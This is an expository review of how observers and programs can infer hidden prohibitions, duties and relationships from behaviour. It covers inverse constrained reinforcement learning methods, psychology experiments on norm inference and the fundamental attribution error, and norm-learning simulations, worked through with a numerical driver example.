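In the second test, 16 volunteers walked across a room to a fixed goal, going around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and let the program infer only which squares were forbidden. They learned what reward the walkers placed on distance from recordings of people making the same walk without the obstacle. The program correctly inferred that there was an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three free squares as forbidden.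 A lower threshold could have added the missing squares, but probably more false ones too.

An obstacle is a physical barrier, so this isn't strictly a test of inferring a duty. But the program's only input is where people walked, so it would have produced the same result if the middle of the floor had been open and someone had asked the volunteers to keep off it.

### Prohibitions that leave no trace

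The program missed the ban on the up-left move because hardly anyone would make that move even if it were allowed. The goal is to the right along the bottom edge, so moving up and left leads away from it. Forbidding the move removes almost no probability, and its absence from the demonstrations is unsurprising.

The same would happen if the driver could also take his car through a ford, with a reward of −9. Even with the track and the bridge closed, he would choose the ford only about once in 400 trips. So even if his employer had strictly forbidden the ford, an observer would have to watch hundreds of trips before his never using it was much evidence of a ban.

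One prohibition can also make another hard to infer. In the walking test, the program missed some of the obstacle's squares because once it had closed the others, the rest were no longer on anyone's route, so closing them too made little difference.

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, found that a program that continues past this point can put prohibitions in the wrong place. They extended the method to settings where moves sometimes fail and tested it on 100 simulated demonstrations. The program had recovered true prohibitions by its fifth pick, but its sixth was a mistaken one, on a square at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. The prohibitions it had not yet found lay outside that area.

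When several sets of prohibitions explain the demonstrations equally well, researchers usually prefer the smallest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that detours around the middle of a map. Three different forbidden regions are consistent with its path, but only the part in the middle row is needed to explain the detour. Preferring small sets is a reasonable way to predict what the agent will do on the same map. But it treats any place without evidence of a prohibition as permitted, which is risky for a newcomer who must go somewhere the demonstrators never went.

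### Why one breach defeats the basic method

If even one demonstration violates a candidate prohibition, that candidate has a likelihood of zero, however well it explains the other demonstrations. Suppose the driver takes the main road with his passenger on 19 trips, but takes the track on the 20th because she needs a hospital. The program must then reject "no track". It can still accept "no bridge", but a driver barred only from the bridge would take the main road 12% of the time. He would be extremely unlikely to take it on 19 trips out of 20.

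A model that allows occasional breaches fits much better. If the driver is under both prohibitions but ignores them on one trip in 20, the same record is more than a quadrillion (10^15) times as probable as under "no bridge" alone. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge the problem and suggest softening the requirement in future work, so that a program could learn rules that people generally respect without anyone first removing the breaches from the data.

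McPherson and colleagues deal with a related case, in which an agent ends up somewhere forbidden by accident. In their simulations, each move has a 10% chance of going in a random other direction, so an agent can't always guarantee staying out of a forbidden square. They represent a prohibition as an upper limit on the probability of entering the square with any one move. A limit of 0 is an absolute ban, and a limit of 1 is no ban. The program finds the strictest limit that all the demonstrators' choices respect, which also gives an estimate of how much risk they accept. Accidental entries don't raise this limit, but a single deliberate move into the square would raise it for everyone.

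### Why the reward has to be known

So far the observer has known how much the driver values each route. If she is wrong about this, she may infer duties that he doesn't have. Suppose there is a free charging station on the main road, which raises the reward of D from −3 to 0. Even if no route were prohibited, the driver would then take D on 61% of trips. An observer who doesn't know about the charger would attribute his preference for the main road to two bans.

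Many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, according to Liu and colleagues, and most methods assume the reward is known and infer only the constraints. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe a method by Lindner and colleagues that does not need the reward and treats all behaviour as unsafe unless it is a mixture of what the demonstrators did. This is cautious, but Kim and colleagues object that a program that can only replay old behaviour may do very badly on a new task.

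Scobee and Sastry suggest two sources for the reward. One is a general assumption, such as that drivers want to minimise their travel time. The other is behaviour from before the prohibition applied, which they used for the walkers. The second is usually better for detecting duties because it reflects the agent's own tastes as well as what everyone wants.

Suppose the driver is under no duty, but the bridge has rough planks and he hates bumps so much that each rough stretch reduces his reward by 5 units. The rewards of the four routes become −6, −12, −7 and −3, and he takes the main road 94% of the time. After five trips by the main road, the odds favour two prohibitions over this dislike by only 1.4 to 1. If he hated bumps a little more, there would be practically no difference between the two explanations, and more trips of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart.

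A trip without the passenger would help distinguish a duty from a dislike. If the prohibitions apply only when she is in the car, the driver has a 53% chance of taking the track when alone, compared with 5% if he hates bumps. One solo trip along the track therefore multiplies the odds of a duty by about 11, while one along the main road multiplies the odds of a dislike by about 13. Either result is more informative than all five trips with the passenger.

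This comparison works only if nothing else changes when she gets out. If he drives alone mainly at weekends, he may take the main road because he isn't in a hurry. The observer should compare trips that are otherwise as similar as possible.

### When a known rule hides a taste

The problem also arises in reverse, when the observer knows the constraint and wants to learn the agent's preferences. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example with two actions, the first with a reward of 0 and the second with a reward of 2. Without a constraint, the agent would choose the second action 88% of the time under the softmax rule. A constraint limits this to at most 75%, so the agent chooses it exactly 75% of the time.

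An observer who doesn't know about the constraint would conclude that the second action is worth 1.1 units more than the first, because that is the difference at which an unconstrained agent chooses it 75% of the time. The true difference is 2. An observer who knows about the constraint can't find the true difference either, because any difference of 1.1 or more would make the agent choose the second action exactly as often as the constraint allows.

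These possibilities lead to different predictions once the limit is lifted. The agent will then choose the second action 88% of the time, but an observer who had settled on a difference of 1.1 would expect 75%, and one who had guessed 10 would expect practically 100%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that some such uncertainty generally arises whenever a constraint is active, meaning that the agent is right at its limit. They also show that the observer can sometimes recover the reward exactly if she knows in advance that it depends on a limited set of features, and if these features don't overlap with the constraint in a particular mathematical sense.

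### Can a prohibition be treated as a penalty?

If a strong enough dislike produces the same behaviour as a prohibition, a program might not need to represent prohibitions. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that constraint inference can often be reduced to ordinary reward inference, in which a program looks for the rewards that best explain an agent's behaviour.

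Many methods that came after Scobee and Sastry's solve three nested problems. In the innermost, the program trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible, minus a weighted penalty for breaking a candidate rule. In the middle one, it adjusts the weight until the agent keeps to the rule. In the outermost, it changes the rule until the agent behaves like the demonstrators. Hugessen and colleagues point out that a penalty of 1 with a weight of 5 has the same effect as a penalty of 5 with a weight of 1. The program can therefore learn the weighted penalty directly and skip the middle problem, provided that the candidate penalty functions include every positive multiple of each candidate. It then has to find a correction to the known reward that makes the demonstrators' behaviour the best choice.

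On five simulated robots, a simple version of this approach generally did at least as well as a standard nested method, and a refined version did better on most measures. On one robot, the refined version also kept breaches close to zero when 20% to 80% of its demonstrations contained a breach. However, results varied a good deal from run to run, and the approach and the nested method used different training algorithms. Hugessen and colleagues don't claim that their approach is always better.

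The argument is convincing for a program that has to reproduce safe behaviour in the setting where it saw the demonstrations. The program still needs to know the ordinary reward, because it learns a correction to that reward. The argument also doesn't establish what the correction represents, which in the driver's case could be a duty to the passenger or a dislike of bumps.

The difference between a penalty and a ban matters when the setting changes. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a demonstrator takes a path that earns 1 instead of one that earns 2 but passes through an unsafe place. A program can explain this choice by a penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe place, which reduces the value of that path to 0.5. In a similar setting where the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe one earns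 0.5, the unsafe path is still worth 1 after the penalty. The program would therefore take it, while a program that had learned a ban would not.

Yue and colleagues tested this in four simulated grids. The programs learned in one version of each grid and then moved to another, where the goal was worth 2 to 15 times as much and moves failed twice as often. Programs that had learned a penalty learned faster at first but entered forbidden squares after the move, while those that had learned a constraint stayed out. Learning a constraint takes more data, however. The theoretical upper limit on the number of samples needed is larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight that an agent gives to a reward one step later. This factor is 100 for γ = 0.9. The advantage of constraints is also smaller for rules that tolerate some breaches, because a learned constraint then no longer guarantees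 safety.

Hugessen and colleagues anticipated part of this, saying that a program can reuse the cost it has learned as a constraint in the new setting, with a new weight. Liu and colleagues doubt that this saves any work, because separating a cost from its weight means solving the constrained problem that the shortcut was supposed to avoid. Their objection seems weaker for an absolute ban, where any positive cost, whatever its size, marks a place as forbidden.

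But the original demonstrations can't show whether the learned cost reflects a ban or a dislike, so someone still has to decide how to read it. A program that treated the driver's hatred of bumps as a ban would make the opposite mistake and predict that he would never use the track, no matter what reason he had.

Raising the stakes can help distinguish a dislike from a prohibition. Suppose the track becomes fast enough to raise the reward of route A from −1 to 5. A driver who hates bumps will now take it 95% of the time, while one under an absolute prohibition will still refuse. The test is less clear for duties that give way in an emergency, such as the trip to the hospital. In those cases, the observer learns how strong the duty is, which is also needed to predict what the driver will do.

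### What narrows the possibilities

Watching an agent do several tasks helps, because each task makes different forbidden options attractive. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot in a kitchen, which shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or clearing the table. They tested the idea on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach different places in a maze. The robot could physically walk through the walls, but a rule forbade it. A program that saw demonstrations of only one task inferred walls that didn't exist, and these would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. When the program fitted a single rule to demonstrations from all ten tasks, it recovered roughly the right walls. Inferring a separate set of walls from each task and then combining the ten results still produced the wrong maze.

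In the driver's case, a trip to a village that he can reach quickly only by the bridge would test "no bridge" by itself. If he crosses the bridge with his passenger, the observer can rule out that prohibition. If he takes a longer route, avoiding the track can't be the whole explanation for his choices.

Identifying a rule exactly would take extremely varied examples of expert behavior. One set of conditions from Kim and colleagues requires as many distinct expert strategies as there are combinations of state and action, which would be 648 for a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves, and the rule must constrain the expert in every one. They call exact recovery a red herring for realistic problems. Instead, they prove that a program that has seen enough tasks will, on average, behave almost as safely and as well as the experts on new tasks of the same kind. The number of tasks it needs grows only with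 the logarithm of the number of candidate rules.

Watching different agents helps rule out personal tastes, as it did with the shop clerks. Suppose one driver in five hates bumps as much as in the example above. If there is no duty, a single driver has a 15% chance of taking the main road with a passenger four times in a row, because he may be one of those who hate bumps. The chance that four different drivers each do so once is only 0.4%.

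A sanction after a breach can restore belief in a prohibition, as the manager's rebuke did in the refund example, but the basic method can't use sanctions as evidence. Sanctions can also reveal a prohibition on something few people would do, such as driving through the ford, but only after somebody has tried it. Liu and colleagues note a growing interest in programs that learn from the moments when a person steps in. Learning this way also helps when people can't operate a machine to demonstrate the right behaviour.

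Asking can reveal such a prohibition before anyone breaks it, but the wording of the question matters. A driver asked "Why did you take the main road?" can give any plausible reason, and the agents in the company chat showed how easily such a reason can hide the true one. "Would you take the track if you were alone?" is a better question, because a driver with a duty to his passenger and a driver who hates bumps should answer it differently. The observer can check the answer the next time the driver is alone.

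## Experiments on how people infer norms and relationships

The customer with the kettle and the observer of the driver both followed Bayes' rule exactly. Psychologists have tested whether people reason roughly this way, mostly by giving them short stories and asking how likely various explanations are.

### A tray and a piece of litter

Tan and Ong recruited 200 Americans online and gave each of them two stories. In the first, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant that has a tray-return station and leaves without returning the tray. Casey, whom Bailey hasn't noticed, has been watching and can either ask Bailey to return it or keep quiet. The second story has the same structure but involves a prohibition. Avery drops some crumpled paper on the ground while walking along a city street, and Darcy is watching.

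A Bayesian model needs priors and likelihoods before it can predict anyone's conclusions. Tan and Ong got them by splitting the questions for each story among five groups of 24 to 51 people:

| Group | What they judged |
|---|---|
| A | How likely the norm is, what each character probably wants, and what they would want if the norm did or didn't exist |
| B | How likely each action is, given what the character wants |
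| C | How likely each action is, given whether the norm exists |
| D | How likely each action is, given both |
| E | How likely the norm and the desires are, given what the characters did |

The answers from groups A to D supplied the numbers for the models, and Tan and Ong compared each model's conclusions with those of group E. They tested the three models described earlier, in which duty and desire affect behaviour separately (joint effect), duty works only through desire (desire mediation), or duty does both (fully connected). They also tested two reduced models, one without norms and one without desires. The correlations with group E's average answers were as follows, where 1 is a perfect match:

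| Model | Tray story | Littering story |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desire only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In both stories, people's beliefs moved in the direction Bayes' rule requires. They thought the norm was less likely to exist after someone broke it, and more likely again if the onlooker objected.

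But in the tray story, the model without norms did exactly as well as the fully connected one, so these correlations are no evidence that people had a norm in mind when they judged Bailey. The other groups' answers are better evidence. People in group D thought Bailey more likely to return the tray if the norm existed, even when they already knew whether Bailey wanted to, which counts against desire mediation. People in group A thought the norm would also change what Bailey wanted, which counts against the joint-effect model. Both of these models still had higher correlations than the fully connected one in this story.

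The littering story separated the models much more clearly, with 0.934 for the fully connected model and 0.772 for desire only. After Avery dropped the paper, the desire-mediation model still gave the norm too high a probability because it attributed the act mainly to Avery's wish to be rid of the paper. Tan and Ong suggest that prohibitions tend to conflict with what people want, which makes the separate influence of the norm easier to detect. Someone may return a tray simply because they are tidy, but few people enjoy carrying litter, so holding on to it is better evidence of a norm.

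This suggests that an observer will usually learn more about a norm from people who give something up to follow it. It probably matters less whether the norm is an obligation or a prohibition, since an obligation to stay late and clean the kitchen conflicts with most people's desires too. Tan and Ong used only one story of each kind, and the two differ in other ways, such as how firmly Americans hold the norm. Each correlation was also computed from only about eight averages, so one badly predicted answer could account for the small differences in the tray story.

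Another problem is that many participants were already certain the norm existed before anyone in the story acted, so their belief had little room to rise when someone complied. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment in a more alien setting, where people have no idea what the norms are.

### Sharing a hot dog

Chen and colleagues studied a different hidden constraint, the relationship between two people, in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 American adults. In one story, Carissa and Josh are at a basketball game and have only enough cash for one hot dog. They can go without, fetch a knife and cut the hot dog in half, or take turns biting it. Depending on the experiment, the story included how close the pair were, how much they wanted the hot dog, or how far away the knives were. Participants rated whatever the story left out, both before and after learning which option the pair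 chose.

In the model, a relationship acts much like a hill or a wall, making some actions more costly than others:

cost(a) = effort(a) + discomfort(a)

discomfort(a) = risk(a) × (1 − I)^γ

Here risk(a) is how much action a exposes the two people to each other, for instance through shared saliva, and I is their intimacy, from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the closest. The exponent γ controls how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy grows. The model subtracts the weighted cost from the weighted value of the outcome, then applies the softmax rule to the available actions. It treats the pair as a single agent making a joint choice.

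Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hot dog is worth 3 units, fetching a knife takes 0.5 units of effort, and taking turns biting the hot dog causes the most formal pair 4 units of discomfort. With γ at 1, the discomfort is 3.6 for two colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1 and 0.4 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9. An observer who first thinks the pair equally likely to be colleagues or a couple should be 93% sure they are a couple after seeing them take turns. If the knives are so far away that fetching one takes 3 units of effort, she should be only 80% sure, because even colleagues might then put up with the discomfort. If the pair are also very hungry, so that the hot dog is worth 5 units, her confidence should fall to 74%.

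The participants' answers showed the same pattern. They took shared bites as a sign of closeness, but a weaker one when the pair badly wanted the food or when avoiding contact would have taken more effort. When they knew the relationship, they took sharing as stronger evidence that a formal pair wanted the food, and declining to share as stronger evidence that a close pair didn't. They also tended to conclude that the knives were far away if a formal pair bit from the same hot dog.

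Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to generate the list of alternative actions, prompting it 20 times for each version of each story. In separate queries, the model scored every action for effort, risk and how fully it would achieve the pair's goal.

The model's predictions correlated with people's average changes of belief at 0.991 in the two experiments about desire for food, 0.987 in the two about relationships between people sharing food, and 0.988 in the last two, which used other kinds of exposure, such as lending a hairbrush, sleeping under the same blanket or comparing salaries. These correlations are close to the maximum of about 0.997 that the noise in people's answers allows. Weights learned only from the food stories still gave a correlation of 0.977 on the others, so the model had not merely captured people's feelings about saliva.

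Two reduced models could each make only one of the two inferences. The first left out discomfort, which made it an ordinary inverse-planning model. It couldn't infer a relationship, and its inferences about desire were nearly the same whatever the relationship was. The second included only discomfort, leaving out value and effort. It correctly inferred closeness from shared bites, but it didn't account for hunger or a distant knife, and it couldn't infer desire.

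### What an average can hide

A correlation of 0.99 between averages means that the model correctly predicts which conditions raise or lower people's beliefs, and by how much compared with other conditions. It doesn't mean that the predicted changes are the right size, since halving every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. It also doesn't mean that the model can predict what one person will think. In Chen and colleagues' data, differences between the experimental conditions account for only 24% to 50% of the variation in individual answers, depending on the question. The rest is variation among answers to the same story in the same condition.

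The model's advantage is less consistent when it predicts individual answers. Adding discomfort to the ordinary inverse-planning model made a typical participant's judgements about relationships between 9 and 88 times as probable, but made judgements about desire in the first experiment only about 8% more probable. The discomfort-only model also came within 8% of the full model in one of the relationship experiments, which suggests that most of what could be predicted there came from the simple cue that people who share bites are close.

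Chen and colleagues report that they had planned to use the fit to individual answers as their main measure and the correlation as a secondary one, but swapped the two. They also report that, after looking at the model's errors, they added a step that gives more weight to the alternatives most relevant to the question. Without that step, the full model predicted individual answers no better than ordinary inverse planning in two of the three experiments about desire. The overall pattern of averages still favours the full model, but the evidence that people infer relationships from costly actions is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

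### Why discomfort is not yet a duty

Discomfort in this model differs from a duty because it depends on how close the pair are and disappears when they are close enough. Two colleagues who share a hot dog may feel awkward, but they haven't broken a rule, whereas a doctor's duty not to date a patient remains even if the two grow close. Enough hunger can outweigh the discomfort, but that alone doesn't distinguish it from a duty, because some models also represent a duty as a penalty that a large reward can outweigh.

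Closeness can also only lower costs in this model. Many duties to a particular person get stronger with closeness, since people generally owe more to a friend than to a stranger. The model has no term for this, so it couldn't represent the driver who takes a slower road for his passenger's sake. It also treats the pair as one agent, so it can't represent someone who reluctantly goes along with a shared choice. Chen and colleagues say that relationships defined by institutional roles and obligations, such as doctor and patient, are outside the scope of their experiments and may need separate, role-based reasoning.

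Still, the experiments show that people can infer an unseen social constraint from a single choice while accounting for the chooser's desires and any physical obstacles, as anyone inferring a hidden duty must.

### Essays written to order

In those experiments, people had to work out a constraint for themselves. In an older line of research, experimenters tell people about the constraint and test whether they allow for it enough. In the first experiment by Jones and Harris, readers thought that writers of pro-Castro essays favored Castro more than writers of anti-Castro essays did, even when an exam question had dictated the side. The difference was about half as large as when the writers had chosen their side.

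Jones and Harris wondered whether some readers had missed or doubted the instructions, so they ran a second experiment with 97 students. This time the essay was the opening speech for a college debate, a setting where people often argue for positions they don't hold. On the same scale from 10 to 70, readers rated speakers assigned to defend Castro's Cuba at 41 on average, and those assigned to attack it at 24. Some readers first had to write an assigned speech themselves, but this made no consistent difference.

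In the third experiment, 121 men listened to a tape of a student preparing and giving a speech on racial segregation. They heard the experimenter give him a list of ready-made arguments, so he didn't need to think of any himself. Listeners rated the speaker's views on a scale from 15 (strongly for segregation) to 105 (strongly against). They rated a northern speaker at 60 when he had been told to defend segregation and at 90 when told to oppose it.

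Readers and listeners understood that the speakers had little choice. In the debate experiment, those who read an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the speaker's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Jones and Harris concluded that people see such a speech as more informative than a rational analysis would suggest.

However, readers in the first experiment disagreed widely about the writer assigned to defend Castro. Their ratings averaged 44 with a variance of 148, while the variance for the other three kinds of writer was never above 18. Some readers seem to have taken the essay almost at face value, while others almost ignored it because of the assignment, so the average describes neither group well.

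Choice also mattered more for unexpected views. In the debate experiment, the average rating of a pro-Castro speaker was 16 points higher if he had chosen his side, but for an anti-Castro speaker the difference was about 1 point. Most students at the time opposed Castro, so readers already expected a speaker to be against him. Similarly, we learn little about a clerk's character or his company's policy when he refuses to lend a stranger his car, because almost anyone would refuse.

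How someone carries out a duty can also reveal their attitude towards it. Jones and Harris had some speakers give a half-hearted speech with arguments on both sides. Readers rated such a speaker's support for Castro at 33 if he had been told to defend Castro and at about 40 if he had been told to attack him. They took the lukewarm performance as a sign that he disagreed with his assigned side. Similarly, an observer who already knows that a clerk has to refuse refunds can still learn something about the clerk's attitude from whether he apologises.

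### Is it a mistake?

Psychologists call the supposed tendency to overrate character and underrate circumstances the fundamental attribution error. Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The “Fundamental Attribution Error” is rational in an uncertain world*, model the objection mentioned earlier, that an assigned essay is still some evidence of the writer's view because not everyone complies. Their model adds the strength of the assignment to the strength of the writer's own view, as with the museum's donation jar, and the total determines how likely the writer is to produce a given essay.

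Walker and colleagues (2022) assume that 88% of people with no view on Castro would write the essay they were told to write, and that opinions about him vary widely around neutral. An ideal observer with these beliefs would rate the pro-Castro and anti-Castro writers about 40 points apart when the writers chose their side, and about 25 points apart when the side was assigned. The gaps in Jones and Harris's first experiment were 42 and 21 points. On these assumptions, readers made slightly more allowance for the assignment than an ideal observer would.

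The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If more than about 98% of neutral people would comply, an ideal observer should learn almost nothing from an assigned essay. Walker and colleagues chose plausible values rather than fitting them to the data, so they show only that rational inference could produce the observed pattern. They also describe more direct evidence from a 1995 study by Morris and Larrick, who repeated the Castro experiment and asked readers to estimate probabilities, such as how likely an opponent of Castro would be to write a pro-Castro essay if told to. On average, readers thought 85% of people would comply, and their judgements of the writer were consistent with their estimates.

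A 1982 experiment by Quattrone is also evidence against the idea that people generally neglect circumstances. He gave readers an essay about legalising marijuana, told them what the writer already thought, and asked how much pressure the writer had been under. Readers inferred some pressure to take the essay's side even when the writer's own opinion was enough to explain it. If people simply overrated character, they should have had no reason to infer pressure as well. The model predicts both results, because neither an opinion nor an instruction fully determines what someone writes.

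This is a good reply to the essay experiments, but it doesn't defend people's judgments in every experiment. Walker and colleagues leave out well-known studies in which one student makes up difficult quiz questions and another has to answer them. Onlookers tend to think the questioner knows more, although the roles were assigned by chance. These studies are closer to the case of the shop clerk, because the role determines which behaviour an observer sees. Someone who meets a clerk only at the refund desk sees him mainly when he may have to refuse.

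People readily use roles to predict behaviour. *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*, by Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger, describes two experiments, each with 300 people, that measured reading times in the same way as the blocked-car study. In one story, you put your car keys and phone on the counter of an auto shop, and someone takes one of them and says "Thank you." Across three such stories, readers took about 450 milliseconds longer over the last words when a customer did what only the mechanic should do, and about 390 milliseconds longer when the mechanic took the wrong thing. Later, 30% of readers misremembered who had acted when it was the customer, compared with 9% when it was the mechanic doing his job.

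The second experiment showed a similar effect for knowledge. Readers slowed down when a fellow patient mentioned the ulcer in "your" stomach, but less so when a doctor did. One comparison lost statistical significance when Baker and colleagues applied their preregistered exclusion rule. They argue that the rule was a mistake because it removed the slow readings they were trying to measure.

These findings are compatible with the essay studies. A reader can expect a mechanic to take the keys because it is his job and still think him helpful for doing it. Jara-Ettinger and Dunham's separate theory of roles would allow for both, since they think it works alongside the theory of minds. But in all of these stories the reader already knows the role or the assignment, so the stories show how people use a known duty. Only the tray and littering stories test whether people can infer a duty.

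### Using these designs to test machines

Researchers could easily give a language model the same stories, but good answers would be hard to interpret. A model trained on large amounts of text has been exposed to many statements that people shouldn't litter. If it answers that a norm against littering probably exists after Darcy objects, the answer may come from that text rather than from Darcy's objection. Tan and Ong's participants also knew about littering norms beforehand, but a model's training text may include descriptions of the experiments themselves, and the Castro study is a textbook example.

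Chen and colleagues' correlations don't show how well a language model makes these inferences either. Their system includes Llama, but Llama only supplied the options and the scores, and the Bayesian model made the inferences.

In a short story, the writer has also already picked out relevant details for the observer. The tray story mentions a tray-return station, and few writers would mention one unless it mattered. In a real restaurant, a newcomer would have to notice the station among everything else in the room and then decide whether it was relevant.

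Some parts of these designs would still be useful for testing machines. Asking for a rating before and after the action, as Chen and colleagues did, separates a model's prior beliefs from what it learned by observing the behaviour. Changing one detail, such as the distance to the knives, tests whether the model allows for competing explanations. Tan and Ong's five sets of questions could also test consistency. A tester could ask a model for its priors and likelihoods in separate conversations, calculate the posterior, and compare it with the model's own conclusion. This would work even for familiar norms, but a model could pass by being consistent about customs it had learned from text.

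Testing whether a machine can discover a norm requires customs it can't have read about. The "daxing" stories, which concern punishment, meet this requirement by describing an invented act in an invented society. A similar version of the tray story would replace the tray with an unfamiliar object, show several strangers handling it, some to their own disadvantage, and then ask what a newcomer should do.

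## Simulations in which programs must recover known rules

Researchers can use simulations, like stories with invented customs, to test whether an observer discovers a rule or already knew it. Because they write the rules and build the agents that follow them, they can also check every rule that an observing program infers against the real ones.

Recordings of real behaviour rarely let researchers check inferred rules against the true ones. Nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers respect, so Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained programs to produce the demonstrations for the driving tests in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

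Recall is the share of the real rules that a program finds, and precision is the share of its reported rules that are real. A program that reported every conceivable rule would have perfect recall and very poor precision.

The drawback of a simulation is that the researchers also decide what the program knows at the start. They may give it a list of possible rules or the agents' exact rewards, or tell it that nobody breaks the rules. The customer with the kettle had none of this help, so a good score in a simulation means little until we know what the program was given.

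### Comparing what agents did with what they could have done

Many early programs for learning norms waited for a sanction and then inferred what had provoked it. This fails in a community where almost everyone complies. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) propose a method that learns from compliance, without observing any sanctions.

The program starts with a plan library, which lists the ways of breaking each task into smaller tasks. All the agents use the same library. The program then processes each observed course of behaviour as follows:

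1. It works out which overall task the agent was carrying out, much as a parser reconstructs the grammar of a sentence from its words.
2. It lists every other plan in the library that starts from the same situation and reaches the same goal.
3. It marks everything the agent did as permitted during that task, and as possibly obligatory.
4. It marks everything that appears in the other plans, but not in the agent's own, as possibly forbidden.

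The program drops a possible obligation when an observed agent completes the task without fulfilling it, and a possible prohibition when an agent breaks it. Each norm applies only during a particular task. In one of Oren and Meneguzzi's examples, a person travelling from Aberdeen to Paris may not pass through London, but the rule doesn't cover someone in London for another reason. The same format could express a duty a driver has only while carrying a passenger.

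In this basic version, one breach permanently removes a norm. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore add a second version that counts the evidence for and against each norm and accepts the norm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. The driver, for example, used the main road on 19 trips and the track once, to reach a hospital. On each of the 19 trips, two of the three routes he did not choose included the track, so the count in favour of "no track" reaches 38. The hospital trip adds 1 to the count against. If the threshold were 10, the program would keep the prohibition that Scobee and Sastry's method had to reject.

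The second version handles obligations less well. It keeps a count of the evidence against each obligation, but no step in the published procedure adds to it, so almost anything an agent has done even once would remain a possible obligation. This looks like an oversight that should be easy to correct.

A more serious weakness is that the program treats all plans as equally attractive. The driver would rarely use the ford even if it were allowed, but the program would report a ban on it after his first trip. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost produce false prohibitions. They add that if two forbidden squares are the only way into a third, the program will report the third as forbidden too. They don't consider this a problem in practice, because an agent that complies can't reach the third square anyway.

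One test, from unpublished work, is described only briefly. Simulated drivers moved around a road network with rules such as a ban on left turns or a duty to pass through a certain place. When every driver complied, the program identified the prohibitions and obligations, but with data from only a few trips it also reported many false obligations. The tested version didn't tie norms to particular tasks. No error rates are given, so the test is evidence that the idea can work, but not of how well it works.

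### An orchard with 68 possible norms

Oldenburg and Tan report error rates. Agents in their simulated orchard gain a reward of 1 for each apple they eat and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and one of three roles, cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian", and the others can recognise its role from its appearance.

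The program represents each norm as a short logical rule. A prohibition has an action and a forbidden result, while an obligation has a trigger, a required result and a deadline. Oldenburg and Tan generated 68 candidate norms, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, by combining a few conditions, such as an agent's role or how dirty the river is, with various numerical limits. The norms range from sensible ones, such as leaving the last apples in an orchard to regrow, to arbitrary ones, such as never moving while facing north.

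An agent that knows the norms usually plans to collect as much reward as it can without breaking a prohibition. When something triggers an obligation, the agent switches to fulfilling it by the most efficient route. The learner uses the same planning method to predict what the others would do under each candidate norm, and updates its belief in that norm by Bayes' rule. It calculates the likelihood of an action by applying the softmax rule to the values the available actions would have if that norm were the only one in force. It also assumes that everyone else already knows the norms, so it does not have to infer what each agent believes about them.

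The learner starts with a belief of 0.05 in every norm and begins to follow a norm once its belief reaches 0.95. The odds must therefore rise from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361. Suppose an agent stands beside an apple in someone else's territory and has five possible actions, one of which takes the apple. Breaking a prohibition carries a penalty of 1 unit, which cancels out the apple's reward. If we ignore everything else, the agent leaves the apple 60% of the time without the norm and 80% of the time with it. Each time an agent leaves such an apple, the odds of the norm rise by a factor of about 1.34, so the learner would need about 20 such observations. If an agent takes the apple, the odds roughly halve, and the learner would need two or three more such observations to make up for it.

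An exact calculation would have to consider every combination of norms, and 68 candidates can combine in about 3 × 10^20 ways. Oldenburg and Tan's learner instead updates the probability of each norm separately, as though the others didn't exist. This makes the problem manageable, but evidence for one norm can't lower the probability of another that would explain the same behavior.

### More real norms and more false ones

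In the main test, three experienced agents, one in each role, followed up to five norms. The full set of five had two prohibitions and three obligations. The learner watched the agents for 300 steps, and Oldenburg and Tan repeated each condition 13 times. In the results below, a norm counts as learned if the learner's belief in it reached 0.95.

| Norms in force | Recall, 75 steps | Precision, 75 steps | Recall, 300 steps | Precision, 300 steps |
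|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

With five norms in force, the learner found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. These averages imply that it had accepted about 13 norms, of which roughly 4 were real. After 75 steps it had accepted about 3, and almost half were real. Watching for longer helped it find more real norms but also led it to accept more false ones. It accepted a similar number of false norms when only one norm was in force, so the share of accepted norms that were real was lower mainly because there were fewer real norms to find.

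One of the two main reasons Oldenburg and Tan give for the false norms is that some candidates follow logically from others. Anyone who never takes an apple from someone else's territory also never takes one there when fewer than three other apples are nearby. The list contains eight such narrower versions, and because the learner can't explain them away, it may accept them all. These errors count against precision but do little harm, because an agent that follows the broader rule loses nothing by also believing the narrower ones.

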